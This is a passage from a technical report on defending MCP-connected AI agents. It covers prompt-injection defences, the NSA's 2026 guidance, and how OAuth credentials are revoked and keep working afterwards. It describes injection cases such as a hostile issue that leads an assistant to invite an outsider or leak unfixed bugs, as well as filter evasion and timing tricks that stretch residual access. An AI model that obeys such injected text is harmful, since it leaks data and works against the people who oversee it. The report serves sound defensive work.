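An organisation can apply rules like these at a gateway, a program that passes messages between its agents and their servers. Errico and two colleagues recommend a gateway because it gives administrators a single place for rules and logs. Their paper reports no tests of the gateway, and all three work for companies with products in this area (Vanta, MintMCP and Darktrace). A gateway can check only the traffic that passes through it. The tracker server on the manager's laptop exchanges messages directly with the assistant, so the company would have to route those connections through the gateway as well.

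### Human approval

The manager knows whether anyone asked for an outside guest, which is information no policy engine has. An approval prompt that shows the full guest list and invitation could therefore stop an attack that follows every written rule. The prompt can't show the manager why the model made the call, and it doesn't help if part of the call is hidden, as in the WhatsApp demonstration.

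There is little evidence about how carefully people read these prompts. Maloyan and Namiot expect some users to click "Allow" out of habit and recommend studying real users. Their figure of 31.7% for attacks across servers assumes careful reading, so the rate with tired or hurried users could be considerably higher. Fewer prompts would probably help. A company could let the assistant search the tracker freely and ask the manager only about outside guests, deletions and other calls that are hard to undo.

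### Sandboxes and limits on outgoing traffic

The converter needs none of the manager's files, so if it runs on the manager's laptop, a sandbox can keep it from reading the configuration file that holds the tracker's API key. This works even if the description is hostile and every other check has failed. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), recommends isolation features built into operating systems, such as AppContainer on Windows and SELinux or AppArmor on Linux.

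For outgoing traffic, it recommends a proxy that allows connections only to listed addresses. This would stop the converter from sending stolen text to an unknown machine, but the assistant could still put the same text in an invitation, because the calendar's address has to be on the list. The Postmark server is also a hard case because its job was to send email, so a filter would have had to detect the extra recipient.

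Sandboxes and network filters are older than language models, and administrators know how to run them. None of the experiments described here measures how much they reduce the harm from prompt injection. They should work well against local servers that try to access files or network addresses they don't need, but much less well when the model misuses a connection that the task requires.

### Which threats have few defences?

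*MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) compares 49 attacks with 13 defences made for MCP. It assigns each attack to the part of the system that could stop it earliest: the model, the application, the client, the server, the network or the registry. It also judges, from each defence's design, whether the defence could detect, block or limit the attack.

Eleven of the 13 defences address tool poisoning. None addresses what the study calls control-flow hijacking, in which hostile text redirects an agent's sequence of calls, as a customer's issue might do to the assistant. The application handles every call before it runs, but no defence covers more than 38% of the attacks that the application is best placed to stop. Only two defences, MindGuard and AIM-Guard-MCP, act on the model's choice of tools and arguments.

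The defences cover network attacks least. Ten of the 13 cover none of these attacks, and the best, a gateway from Lasso Security, covers half. (According to the study's text, only that gateway covers any, but its table also lists 25% coverage for two others.) This gap may be less serious than the figures suggest, because the study includes only defences made for MCP. Ordinary web encryption already prevents much of the interception and tampering in this group when operators set it up properly.

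The selection also affects the other gaps, because the 13 defences don't include Progent, CaMeL or ToolGuardian, which do check calls before they run. Rostamzadeh and colleagues judged designs rather than testing them, so a defence can count as covering an attack that it would often fail to stop.

Published tests can also mislead. The first version of *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) presented the results of one component, a rule engine, as those of the whole system. It also ranked the system against other defences that the researchers hadn't run under the same conditions. They later corrected the results and withdrew the ranking.

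### The NSA's guidance of May 2026

On 20 May, the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center announced guidance for organisations that use MCP in sensitive or critical work (NSA, 2026). The NSA's main argument is that these organisations can't rely on the protocol for security and must add their own controls. Four of the nine recommendations are about managing software: choosing servers that are still maintained, keeping an inventory and installing patches, logging every call, and scanning the organisation's own network for unapproved MCP servers. The other five deal more directly with injected instructions.

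| NSA recommendation | Closest evidence from tests |
| --- | --- |
| Separate tools according to the sensitivity of their data | Strict isolation between servers stopped most attacks across them, but also about a third of ordinary tasks |
| Check arguments against a schema and the intended context | Progent and ToolGuardian did well in small tests of rules for calls |
| Sandbox tools and restrict their permissions | No measurement against prompt injection |
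| Sign messages and give them an expiry time | AttestMCP did well against fixed attacks, but the test didn't isolate the effect of signing |
| Filter outputs for hidden instructions | Adaptive attacks beat most of twelve defences that worked on the model or its text |

The words "intended context" are essential to the second recommendation, because a schema check alone would pass the hostile invitation, which has a valid date, valid addresses and a description of reasonable length. To reject it, the check must compare the invitation with what the manager asked for. The guidance doesn't explain how to supply that information to the check, but Progent, CaMeL and ToolGuardian are attempts to do so.

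Filtering, the fifth defence, is the weakest if an organisation relies on it alone. The NSA suggests limiting length, searching for forbidden keywords and detecting indirect injection, but an attacker can reword an issue until it passes. Filters still stop careless attacks and take little effort to run. The NSA is more cautious about proxies built specifically for MCP, which it describes as limited and still maturing, particularly for sensitive data.

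None of the guidance's nine recommendations covers approval prompts, even though it criticises them at length. The guidance also cites the November 2025 version of MCP, so its advice on protecting sessions is partly out of date.

The NSA's advice to log every call is still useful. Each record should include the exact arguments, the identities involved and, where feasible, a fingerprint of the result. Such a log would let the company find out what the assistant did after reading the issue and which of its credentials it used, though it wouldn't have stopped the hostile invitation.

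## How is a credential revoked, and when does it stop working?

Suppose the company's log shows that the assistant followed instructions in a hostile issue and invited an outsider to Friday's meeting. An administrator wants to end the assistant's calendar access now, but its access token may not expire for most of an hour. Revocation means withdrawing a credential before it expires. Someone has to record that the credential is no longer valid, and every service that accepts it has to act on that record, which can happen much later. Access that still works after someone has ordered its revocation is called residual access, and how long it lasts depends mainly on how the service checks tokens.

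### Signed tokens and looked-up tokens

Some access tokens are self-contained signed records, which the calendar server can check with the authorization server's public key without contacting any other server. Other tokens are random strings, so the calendar server has to send them to the authorization server, which looks up what they permit.

When the administrator revokes a looked-up token, the authorization server updates its record and the next lookup fails. The authorization server also updates its record for a revoked self-contained token, but the calendar server never checks that record. The token's signature is still valid and its expiry time hasn't changed, so the calendar server keeps accepting the token until it expires.

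OAuth's revocation standard, *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013), says that revoking a self-contained token immediately requires a further exchange between the authorization server and the resource server, which no standard defined at the time. An authorization server can replace its signing key, but that invalidates every token it signed with the old key, including those of agents that should keep their access.

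### What a revocation request does

Under the RFC 7009 standard, the authorization server has an address for revocation requests. The client sends a token there, along with its client ID and any client secret. The server checks that it issued the token to this client, invalidates the token and replies with HTTP code 200.

A 200 reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the token was revoked. The server also returns 200 for a token it doesn't recognise, because an invalid token is already useless, so a script that sends a garbled token gets the same reply as one that sends the right token. Revocation may also take time to reach all of the authorization server's machines. If the reply is 503 (service unavailable), the client must assume that the token still exists.

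Only the client that holds a token can use this procedure to revoke it. That works when the manager logs out or uninstalls the assistant, which are the cases Lodderstedt and colleagues describe. They say the standard isn't generally meant to protect against stolen tokens. In an emergency, the administrator no longer trusts the client, which may be on a stolen laptop. The administrator then needs another way to revoke the token, such as a settings page, and the standard leaves its design to each authorization server. The IETF draft *Global Token Revocation* (2026) would let an organisation's identity provider or security tools request that all of a user's tokens be revoked.

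### Why the refresh token has to go too

If the administrator revokes only the access token, the assistant's next call fails with a 401 error. Its client then exchanges the refresh token for a new access token, as it would if the old one had expired, and repeats the call, so the interruption may last only a second.

RFC 7009 allows this outcome because a server that receives a request to revoke an access token "may" also cancel the refresh token, but doesn't have to. An authorization server must support revoking refresh tokens, and if it can also revoke access tokens, revoking a refresh token "should" cancel all access tokens that came from the same approval. The administrator should therefore revoke the refresh token or the manager's whole approval. Even then, if the server can't revoke access tokens, the current one works until it expires.

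OAuth 2.0 has no rule about when a refresh token expires and describes these tokens only as "typically long-lasting", according to *OAuth 2.0 Refresh Token and Authorization Expiration* (Watson, 2026). Many user approvals also have no end date. Watson's draft would have the authorization server tell the client how long it may hold a refresh token without using it, and how long the user's approval lasts. In the draft's example, these limits are 7 days and 10 days. An assistant that renewed on time could keep its access for the full 10 days, long enough to make 1,728,000 calls at two a second.

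MCP requires authorization servers to rotate refresh tokens for public clients, which are programs such as desktop applications that can't keep a client secret. Each exchange returns a new refresh token and invalidates the old one. If a thief and the assistant both use the same refresh token, the second attempt fails, which can expose the theft. The authorization server can't determine which of them is the thief, so under the draft standard *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2026), it revokes the active refresh token and the approval behind it. The manager then has to sign in again.

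Rotation doesn't stop an assistant that hostile text has misdirected, because the assistant is the rightful holder and receives a new token each time. It also detects theft only while both the assistant and the thief keep renewing. If the administrator shuts down the assistant but leaves its approval in place, a thief with the latest refresh token can renew it indefinitely, because no second client will present an old token and trigger detection. Some servers weaken the protection further by also accepting the previous refresh token, presumably so that a client that loses a reply on a bad connection isn't locked out. A developer who uses the name neilmadden-teya objected to this practice in a bug report, *Allowing the previous refresh token makes RT rotation useless*.

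### Token introspection

A service can check for revocation by asking the authorization server about each token it receives. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (RFC 7662; Richer, 2015) defines the request. The calendar server sends the token and gets back a record with one required field, `active`, which is true or false. The record may also list the token's scopes, user, audience and expiry time. The calendar server has to authenticate itself first, so that strangers can't test guessed tokens.

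The authorization server must make every applicable check, including one for revocation, before it answers "true". If it answers "false", it shouldn't give a reason, so the calendar's log won't show whether a call failed because the administrator revoked the token or because the token had expired. Introspection also works with signed tokens, so a company can add it without changing its token format.

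Checking with the authorization server on every call adds delay and traffic, so the calendar server may store (cache) the answer and reuse it for a while. If the administrator revokes the token during that time, the calendar server still accepts it. The calendar server must not use a cached answer after the expiry time given in the reply, but RFC 7662 sets no other maximum. Richer notes that highly sensitive services can turn caching off.

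### Published status lists

A status list lets the calendar server download the status of many tokens at once. *Token Status List (TSL)* (Looker, Bastian and Bormann, 2026) proposes a signed list that is essentially a long row of bits. Each token contains the list's address and a position in the row. The calendar server first checks the token's signature and expiry time, then looks at the bit in that position, where 0 means valid and 1 means revoked. In November 2026 the proposal was with the editors who prepare IETF standards for publication.

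At one bit per token, a list covering a million tokens takes up 125 kilobytes before compression. The authorization server can't tell from a request for the list which token the calendar server wants to check. With two bits per token, the list can also mark a token as suspended, which would suit an agent that the company is still investigating.

A status list can be much more out of date than a cached introspection answer. The example list in the draft has a refresh interval of 43,200 seconds, or 12 hours. If the assistant's token has an hour left, it will probably expire before the calendar server downloads a list that shows the revocation. The delay can approach two intervals if the authorization server publishes on a fixed schedule. This happens when a token is revoked just after one list is published and the calendar server downloads that list just before the next one appears, then keeps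 it for a full interval. Looker and colleagues recommend counting the interval from the download because this spreads out the downloads. For critical uses, they describe a stricter version in which the service counts from the time of publication.

| Standard | Required | Optional or only recommended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revocation (RFC 7009) | Support for revoking refresh tokens; a check that the token belongs to the client making the request | Support for revoking access tokens; cancelling the refresh token along with an access token |
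| Introspection (RFC 7662) | The `active` field; all checks that apply to the token; authentication of the service that asks | All other fields; caching, and how long it lasts |
| Status lists (draft) | A signed or similarly protected list; rejection of a token whose position isn't on the list | An expiry time and refresh interval; how often the service downloads the list |

### How many calls get through

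Suppose the assistant makes two calls a second, and the administrator revokes both its tokens when the access token has an hour left. If the calendar server checks only the signature, it can accept 2 × 3,600 = 7,200 more calls. If it uses introspection and caches each answer for 60 seconds, it can accept 2 × 60 = 120 more.

In general, the most calls that can get through is

*calls per second × the smaller of (seconds until the token expires, seconds for which the service may rely on an old answer).*

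A service that never rechecks a credential with the authorization server can keep accepting it until it expires. Any delay within the authorization server makes the service's information more out of date.

At two calls a second, 120 is the maximum, reached when the revocation comes just after the calendar server has stored an answer. For a revocation at a random moment, the average is about 60. A compromised agent may send calls much faster unless the calendar server limits the rate. The number of calls is also a poor measure of harm, because the assistant needs only one to send details of an unfixed security bug to an outsider.

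If the calendar server runs as several copies, each with its own cache, the copies stop accepting the token at different times. Since July, any copy can answer any MCP request, so for up to a minute some calls fail and others succeed. An administrator who sees one test call fail may conclude too early that access has ended.

### Short lifetimes, load and outages

A company can shorten the time an agent keeps access after revocation by issuing shorter-lived tokens or checking them more often, but both make the company depend more on the authorization server. The table assumes 1,000 agents that each make two calls a second, a single cache for the calendar server, and a new token for each agent whenever the old one expires. It also assumes that the calendar server refuses any call it can't check, and that the administrator has revoked the refresh token.

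| How the calendar server checks | Most calls by one agent after revocation | Requests to the authorization server per second | If the authorization server fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Signature only, one-hour tokens | 7,200 | 0.3 | All agents stop within an hour |
| Signature only, five-minute tokens | 600 | 3 | All agents stop within five minutes |
| Introspection, 60-second cache | 120 | 17 | All agents stop within a minute |
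| Introspection on every call | 0, apart from delays in the authorization server | 2,000 | All agents stop at once |

Shortening token lifetimes from one hour to five minutes cuts the maximum delay to a twelfth but requires twelve times as many renewals. Looker and colleagues list the extra work for the issuer as a drawback of short-lived tokens, though 1,000 agents renewing every five minutes make only about three requests a second. The option in the last row requires much more work, and an outage of even a few seconds interrupts every agent.

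The company could instead let the calendar server accept tokens it can't check during an outage. That keeps the agents working, but it also lets an attacker prolong their own access by overloading the authorization server. The status list draft says a service should reject a token if it can't obtain or verify the list.

A service can check some calls more strictly than others. The calendar server could check only the signature when the assistant reads events, and use introspection without a cache before it deletes a meeting or invites someone from outside the company. This would probably avoid most of the load while stopping the most harmful calls almost immediately after revocation. It would do little for the issue tracker, where the danger comes from reading.

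Without revocation of the refresh token, the first two rows have no such limit. Five-minute tokens then only make the assistant renew more often.

### What MCP says about revocation

MCP's current specification defines no procedure for revoking access. Its authorization pages recommend short-lived access tokens, without saying how short, and require the refresh token rotation described above. They don't require an authorization server to accept revocation requests or a client to send one when the user removes a connection. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no revocation procedure among the changes between the November 2025 and July 2026 versions.

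An MCP server must answer an invalid token, including a revoked one, with a 401 error. But the specification doesn't say how the server should detect that a token has been revoked. A calendar server that checks only signatures can follow MCP's rules and still accept a revoked token until it expires.

The MCP project treats the authorization server as outside its scope. In *OIDC-Flavored Refresh Token Guidance*, a proposal the project has adopted, Dawson (2026) considered giving authorization servers guidance on refresh tokens but left this to the OAuth standards. This avoids a second set of rules for the same servers. But OAuth makes revocation of access tokens optional, so a developer who follows both MCP and OAuth may still build a service on which nobody can revoke an access token before it expires.

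Dawson also found that major MCP clients, including Claude, Cursor and VS Code, weren't explicitly requesting refresh tokens. Some authorization servers issue them anyway. When a server didn't, users had to sign in again each time an access token expired. The July version explains how to request a refresh token, a change the Agentic AI Foundation links to agents that run long tasks. The change will make these agents more convenient to use, but it will also leave administrators with more long-lived credentials to revoke.

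### API keys, SSH keys and other stored secrets

The tracker's API key has no refresh token and often no expiry date. To revoke it, someone has to log in to the tracker, delete the key there, and create a new one for any program that still needs access. Removing the old key from the laptop isn't enough, because the other copies still work.

An API key may stop working sooner after someone deletes it than a signed token would, because the service usually looks up the key in its own database and can reject the next call. The greater risk is that nobody remembers the key exists, since it can work for years rather than expiring within hours like an access token.

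SSH keys, which people and programs use to log in to remote machines and upload code, come in pairs. The private key is on the connecting machine, such as a laptop, and each service that accepts it has a copy of the matching public key. An administrator revokes access by removing the public key from every service that has it.

Remote MCP servers also hold their own tokens for the APIs they call. Revoking the assistant's token stops the assistant from using the MCP server, but the server's own tokens still work. Similarly, NHIMG, a website about the credentials that programs use, warns that an OAuth token can still work at the target service after someone removes the MCP connection that used it. NHIMG advises security teams to revoke the approval and the refresh tokens too, and then confirm that the service rejects the old credential. It gives no figures for how often teams miss this, but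 the problem follows from how OAuth works.

### One key for several agents

Suppose the company gives the same tracker key to five agents and one of them starts copying security bugs. The tracker can't use the key to tell the agents apart, so the administrator can't revoke that agent's key without also cutting off the other four.

If an attacker has a copy of the key, removing it from the agent's configuration or blocking the agent's network address doesn't help, because the attacker can use the key from another machine.

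OAuth's designers were trying to solve the same problem with passwords. According to the Hardt draft, when several applications share a person's password, the person can't cut off one of them without changing the password for all. Giving each agent its own key solves the problem at the tracker, and the tracker's log can then show which agent made each call. The administrator has five keys to manage instead of one, but can revoke a suspect agent's key without shutting down the other four agents.

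Using OAuth doesn't automatically give each agent separate access. If all five agents work under a single approval from the manager, revoking that approval ends access for all of them. To be able to stop just one agent, the company would need a separate approval for each.

### What GitHub and Elastic offer

In August 2026, the code-hosting service GitHub began letting administrators bulk-revoke a single type of credential, such as personal access tokens (GitHub's version of an API key), SSH keys or tokens issued to OAuth applications. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* explains that its emergency controls previously applied to all of a user's credentials at once. Administrators can do this for one user or a whole organisation, through the website or GitHub's API.

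GitHub distinguishes revoking a credential from deauthorizing it. Deauthorizing withdraws the credential's approval under the organisation's single sign-on system without deleting the credential. GitHub records both actions in the audit log and emails the people affected.

These controls cover SSH keys and static tokens, which RFC 7009 doesn't. But bulk revocation works by credential type, not by agent. If a developer has created a personal access token for each of five agents, bulk revocation of that type removes all five tokens. The developer's SSH keys would still work, which is useful only if the administrator is sure the attacker doesn't have them.

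Elastic, a search software company, lets outside AI applications use its Agent Builder tools through MCP. According to Elastic's *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, an administrator can revoke one user's connection or an entire OAuth client with all its connections. If the administrator revokes only the connection, the user can approve the same application again, and could restore the access just by clicking through a familiar sign-in page. Revoking the client prevents anyone from reconnecting through it, so its users have to wait for another one.

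Elastic states that revoking a client ends all its connections "immediately", but also that existing tokens stop working "at the next validation". Both are true if Elastic validates the token on every call. If it caches the result, a revoked token could keep working until the cached result expires, and the documentation doesn't specify how long that takes. GitHub's announcement doesn't specify how quickly its revocations take effect either. A company that needs to know the delay would have to measure it by revoking a test credential and using it repeatedly until the service refuses it.

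Elastic also warns that removing a user from a company's identity provider doesn't revoke that user's connections. When the release manager leaves the company, an administrator has to find the assistant's connection in Elastic and revoke it by hand.

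## Can an organisation cut off an agent's connections from one place?

An administrator can revoke the release manager's calendar approval in a minute or two, if they know it exists. A large company has far more approvals to find. Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors* quotes an IT engineer whose company has 2,000 employees using Claude's connectors. If each employee had approved seven services by hand, the company would have 14,000 approvals across seven vendors' authorization servers.

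The company's identity provider, the system that signs employees in and decides what they may reach, has no record of these approvals. It signs the manager in to the assistant and to the calendar, but when the assistant asks for calendar access, the OAuth exchange runs directly between those two, without the identity provider (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026, *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*). So disabling a departing manager's company account doesn't end the assistant's access, as Elastic warns its customers.

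According to the June announcement from the Model Context Protocol project, separate approvals also prevent security teams from applying one policy or keeping one audit trail, and employees can connect a personal account to a work tool by mistake. The Agentic AI Foundation adds that people who see constant requests start approving them without reading them.

### One approval for the whole company

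Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an optional MCP extension, has the identity provider approve connections in place of each employee. It began as a proposal by Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*. Administrators list the MCP servers that employees may use and set rules by group or role. If the company brings the assistant and the calendar under this system, a connection works as follows:

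1. **Sign-in.** The manager signs in to the assistant through the identity provider, which gives the assistant an ID token, a signed statement of who the manager is. It may also give the assistant a refresh token. The calendar accepts neither of them.
2. **Policy check.** The assistant sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for access to the calendar, listing the scopes it wants. The identity provider confirms that it issued the ID token to this assistant. It then applies the administrator's rules on whether this assistant may act for this person at this service. It can allow fewer scopes than the assistant requested, or make the manager sign in again by a stronger method.
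3. **Grant.** If the rules allow the connection, the identity provider signs an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG. This short-lived token names the manager, the assistant and the calendar's authorization server, and has an expiry time. It can't open the calendar either.
4. **Exchange.** The assistant presents the ID-JAG to the calendar's authorization server, along with its own client credentials. That server checks the signature, the expiry time, and that the grant names both this server and this assistant. It then issues an ordinary access token.
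5. **Calls.** The assistant attaches the access token to each request, as it would after a normal approval. When the token expires, the assistant gets another in the background.

The manager sees one sign-in page and no consent page. The calendar's authorization server "should not" issue a refresh token in step 4, because the assistant is meant to go back to the identity provider, which applies the rules again each time it issues a grant. This repeated check gives the company central control.

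The calendar's vendor still decides whether to honour a grant, which scopes to allow and how long its own access tokens last. It also has to match the person in the grant to one of its accounts. WorkOS, a company that sells sign-in software, warns that a matching mistake can leave one employee with two accounts. An administrator who later cuts off one account at the vendor may then miss the other.

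### Status and adopters

The MCP project declared the extension stable on 18 June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, under the name Cross App Access. Anthropic added it to Claude, Claude Code and Cowork, and Microsoft's code editor VS Code also supports it. The project listed Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase as supporting it on the server side, with Slack to follow. Anthropic listed HubSpot, Ramp and Webflow among the first customers.

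In November, Okta opened its agent products to companies that use a different identity provider. According to the Japanese news report *Okta、「Okta for AI Agents」の複数サードパーティ製IdPの標準対応を発表* (クラウド Watch, 2026), these companies can keep their employees' and agents' identities with Ping, Descope, Oracle or another provider that supports Cross App Access.

Seven services is few compared with the more than 950 servers in Claude's directory in July, though others have probably joined since. The identity provider, the client and the server's authorization server must also all support the extension, which is useful only when they work together, according to the charter of an interest group that the Model Context Protocol project set up in June. The group collects reports of combinations that fail and of identity providers that can't yet issue or check an ID-JAG.

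The ID-JAG isn't a finished standard. In October it was still a working-group document at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), in a version from May that Parecki and colleagues had marked to expire on 22 November. In August, DeCock (2026) reported in *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* that the IETF's steering group had approved the more general standard on which the ID-JAG is based.

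### Does access end immediately?

According to Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, revocation happens at the identity provider, "taking effect immediately across all MCP clients". This is true of new grants, because once the administrator changes the rule, the identity provider refuses the assistant's next request for an ID-JAG, whichever laptop it comes from.

The identity provider can't cancel access tokens the assistant already holds, because the calendar's authorization server issued them. When the assistant makes a call, the calendar server accepts its token, and neither server contacts the identity provider.

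To find the longest delay, suppose that an ID-JAG lasts 300 seconds, an access token lasts 3,600 seconds, and the administrator cuts off the assistant just after it has received a new ID-JAG. The assistant can redeem the grant at any time in the next 300 seconds, because the calendar's authorization server checks only what the grant says and who presents it. If the assistant waits until the last moment, it gets a new access token with its full lifetime ahead of it:

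*300 + 3,600 = 3,900 seconds, or 65 minutes.*

The assistant can use that ID-JAG more than once, because the IETF draft lets a client resubmit the same grant until it expires.

An ordinary client redeems each grant immediately and asks for another when its access token expires, so a cut-off at a random moment leaves about 30 minutes of access on average. An attacker who controls the client could time these steps to get the full 65 minutes.

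The delay can be much longer. The IETF draft's examples also use a 300-second grant, but their access tokens last 86,400 seconds (one day).

| Access token lifetime | Longest access after the cut-off, with a 300-second grant | Most calls at two a second |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 1,200 |
| 1 hour (assumed above) | 65 minutes | 7,800 |
| 24 hours (IETF draft's examples) | 24 hours 5 minutes | 173,400 |

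The draft's figures are only examples, and they are inconsistent. The timestamps in its sample grants give a lifetime of 1,000 seconds in one place and 60 seconds in another. But developers copy sample values, and if a vendor copied the day-long token lifetime, a dismissed employee's assistant would keep its access until the next day.

Anthropic's announcement is worded more carefully than the MCP page. It says administrators can shorten the lifetime of access tokens so that a departing employee's access "expires fast", which implies a delay. But a customer's administrator may not be able to do this. According to Anthropic's developer document *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors*, the service's authorization server sets the lifetime of the access token, and the customer's identity provider sets only that of the ID-JAG (five minutes in the calendar example). So only the calendar's vendor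 can shorten the access token's one-hour lifetime.

Token introspection doesn't solve this by itself. The calendar server could check the token with its authorization server on every call and still get the answer "active", because the administrator made the change at the identity provider. Either the identity provider has to notify the vendor, or the administrator has to revoke the token at the vendor as well, a separate step that central control was supposed to make unnecessary.

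The 65-minute limit also depends on the vendor following the draft's advice not to issue refresh tokens. If the vendor issues one anyway, the assistant can renew its access without going back to the identity provider, so cutting it off there might have no effect for weeks.

The assistant also holds a long-lived credential. Anthropic's developer guide explains that Claude receives a refresh token from the identity provider at sign-in and uses it to get new ID-JAGs without involving the user. If an administrator blocks only the calendar, Claude can still use that token to get grants for every other approved service. If the assistant is compromised, the administrator should revoke the refresh token as well as change the calendar rule.

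### Telling other services that access has ended

The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets an identity provider notify the calendar's vendor. The two organisations set up a stream, over which one sends the other signed messages about security events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines what the messages mean. DeCock counts eight types of event in it, including the end of a session, a change of credential and a device that no longer meets the company's rules.

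When an administrator disables the manager's account, the identity provider could send the calendar's vendor an event to signal that the manager's session has ended. The vendor matches the event to its own account for the manager and cancels the access tokens it issued for that account. If the calendar server also uses introspection with a 60-second cache, at most about 120 more calls get through after the event arrives, instead of 7,800.

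Several things can slow this down or stop it. If a vendor collects events every five minutes instead of receiving them as they happen, this can add a delay of up to five minutes. Cancelling a token has no effect on a calendar server that checks only signatures. The vendor also decides how to respond to an event, because the event is a report rather than a revocation request of the kind in the Global Token Revocation draft. If an event identifies only the manager, the vendor may have to sign the manager out to stop the assistant.

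Adoption seems to be patchy. CAEP leaves many choices to developers, so two products can both support it and still fail to exchange events. A new interoperability profile narrows those choices by fixing, for example, the signature method and the operations that both sides must support. Members of the OpenID Foundation were due to finish voting on the profile on 10 October 2026. DeCock hoped it would improve both interoperability and adoption, which suggests neither was good in August.

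MCP's guide to Enterprise-Managed Authorization has no step for clients or servers to set up these signals, so a service can fully support the extension without ever receiving notice that an employee has left. Before relying on a central cut-off, a company would need to ask each vendor whether it accepts CAEP events and whether it cancels existing tokens in response.

*Okta builds shared architecture for agent runtime security* (Anthony, 2026) describes an alliance in which Okta, Amazon's cloud business AWS and the security company CrowdStrike combine identity signals with controls on running agents. That could help a company that buys from all three, but the company may also use tools from other vendors, such as a calendar, that the alliance doesn't cover.

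### Okta's kill switch

Okta for AI Agents, which keeps a record of each agent that a company has registered, has what Okta calls a kill switch. The name suggests a single button, possibly an automatic one. According to a support page from Okta, as it stood in June 2026, it is a manual procedure in which an administrator disables three things:

- the agent's record
- the application linked to the agent
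- the authorization server associated with it

With all three disabled, the agent can't obtain new tokens, but its existing tokens remain valid until they expire or the administrator revokes them. The kill switch therefore has the same gap as a policy change in Enterprise-Managed Authorization. It may also stop more than the administrator intended, since other agents that depend on the same authorization server presumably couldn't obtain new tokens either.

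Unusual behaviour or a broken policy doesn't trigger the switch automatically. For a fast response, Okta advises companies to set up alerts in their security monitoring system and write down the steps in advance for whoever is on duty. Okta plans to add automatic triggers. Until a company has them, an agent keeps its access for the time a person takes to react plus the remaining life of the tokens. If it takes 20 minutes to notice the alert and disable the three items, an assistant making two calls a second makes 2,400 calls in that time.

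### Connections the identity provider doesn't control

Suppose the manager also has a personal AI assistant from another company, signs in to it with a private email address, and connects it to the work calendar through the ordinary consent page. The identity provider may have signed the manager in to the calendar, but it has no record of the assistant. Anthropic lets administrators require that a connector use only the company's identity provider, which keeps personal accounts out of the company's Claude but has no effect on another vendor's assistant. To block that assistant, the calendar's vendor would have to refuse approvals made through the ordinary consent page for all of the company's accounts.

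The extension's steps create new tokens but don't cancel existing ones. If the manager approved the assistant by hand last spring, the refresh token from that approval may still work after the company moves to central control. Someone has to revoke the old approvals at each service as part of the move.

An assistant that runs entirely on a laptop may not qualify for central control. Parecki and colleagues recommend ID-JAGs only for clients that can store a secret securely, and a program installed on thousands of laptops generally can't. They direct such programs to the ordinary consent page instead, and also let an AI agent use that page when an authorization server doesn't support ID-JAGs. MCP's guide is stricter in one respect, because it rules out the consent page when a server requires the extension.

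The tracker's API key is outside the system too, because it never passed through an authorization server. Disabling the manager's account at the identity provider doesn't stop the key from working, either on the laptop or anywhere it has been copied. Before central approval arrived, some companies gave employees keys like this to connect agents at all. In Anthropic's announcement, the security executive Bil Harmer says that anyone who wanted to use Supabase through Claude had to own the organisation's account or hand out personal access tokens to the team. Adopting the extension doesn't revoke those tokens.

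Many services can't take part yet. The Model Context Protocol project says the extension is never active by default, so both sides have to add it. For Claude, the service's authorization server must already have a fixed client ID on file, so a vendor that relies on clients registering themselves has to change its setup first. The extension doesn't help with a server that requires no authentication, because that server doesn't use tokens. The company would have to put such a server behind something that does require authentication, or take it off the network.

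A company may also have more than one identity provider, for example after buying another business. *Is IETF's ID-JAG the AI Agent Identity Solution?* (Sander, 2025) argues that the design assumes a single shared provider and fails in complex organisations with several. That may be too strong, because the IETF draft allows a service to trust more than one provider. But the administrator then has to cut off access at each of them and know which one issued the assistant's grants.

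Even inside the system, an administrator may not be able to stop a single agent. The identity provider can refuse grants to one person, to one application, or to one person's use of one application at one service. If the manager runs five agents inside the same application, all five share the same user and client ID. The ID-JAG has an optional field for the agent acting on the manager's behalf, but the draft doesn't define how an identity provider should check that agent or decide whether to fill in the field. Delegation between agents makes it even harder to stop just one of them.

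### Control over individual tool calls

Obot's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up* explains that the extension controls only whether a given user can access a given MCP server. If a hostile issue gets the manager's assistant to invite an outsider to Friday's meeting, the extension does not block the invitation, because the rules allow the manager to use the calendar server. The identity provider approved that connection before the assistant read the issue and is not involved in the call that sends the invitation.

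An administrator can limit the damage by approving less access. The IETF draft allows a grant to include structured details as well as scopes, and its example limits a chat client to reading messages. But a similar grant for creating events would still permit the hostile invitation, as would a narrow scope.

Checking individual calls requires a separate product. *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026) describes a gateway, presented by Okta in September, that decides whether to allow each action as it happens. A gateway could stop an agent faster than changing its grants would, because it can refuse the next call even when the token is still valid. However, the personal assistant's calls wouldn't pass through it.

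The service can also require approval for a particular action. DeCock describes an early IETF draft, the OAuth Transaction Authorization Challenge, using the example of an agent about to send $5,000. The bank's server refuses the request and returns a signed description of the payment. The agent's client takes the description to the authorization server, which asks the right person to approve the payment and then issues a token for that payment only. The agent can't reword the description without breaking the signature.

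For the hostile invitation, the manager would see the outsider's address in a request from the calendar rather than the assistant. An administrator who had already cut off the assistant could also set the authorization server to refuse every such approval, so a leftover access token couldn't complete calls that need approval. The draft depends on Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth feature for describing permissions in detail. In August, DeCock's employer, Duende, which makes authorization server software, was still considering whether to support it.

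## Why can an agent's work continue after its access is revoked?

Suppose the release manager's assistant asks the calendar server to move 200 meetings to make room for the release. The server checks the assistant's token and accepts the request as one long job. An hour later, while the job is still running, the administrator revokes the token. If the server doesn't check the token again during the job, the revocation blocks the assistant's next request but doesn't stop this job.

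Stopping the model, revoking its credentials and ending its work are separate steps. The table adapts a comparison from *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026).

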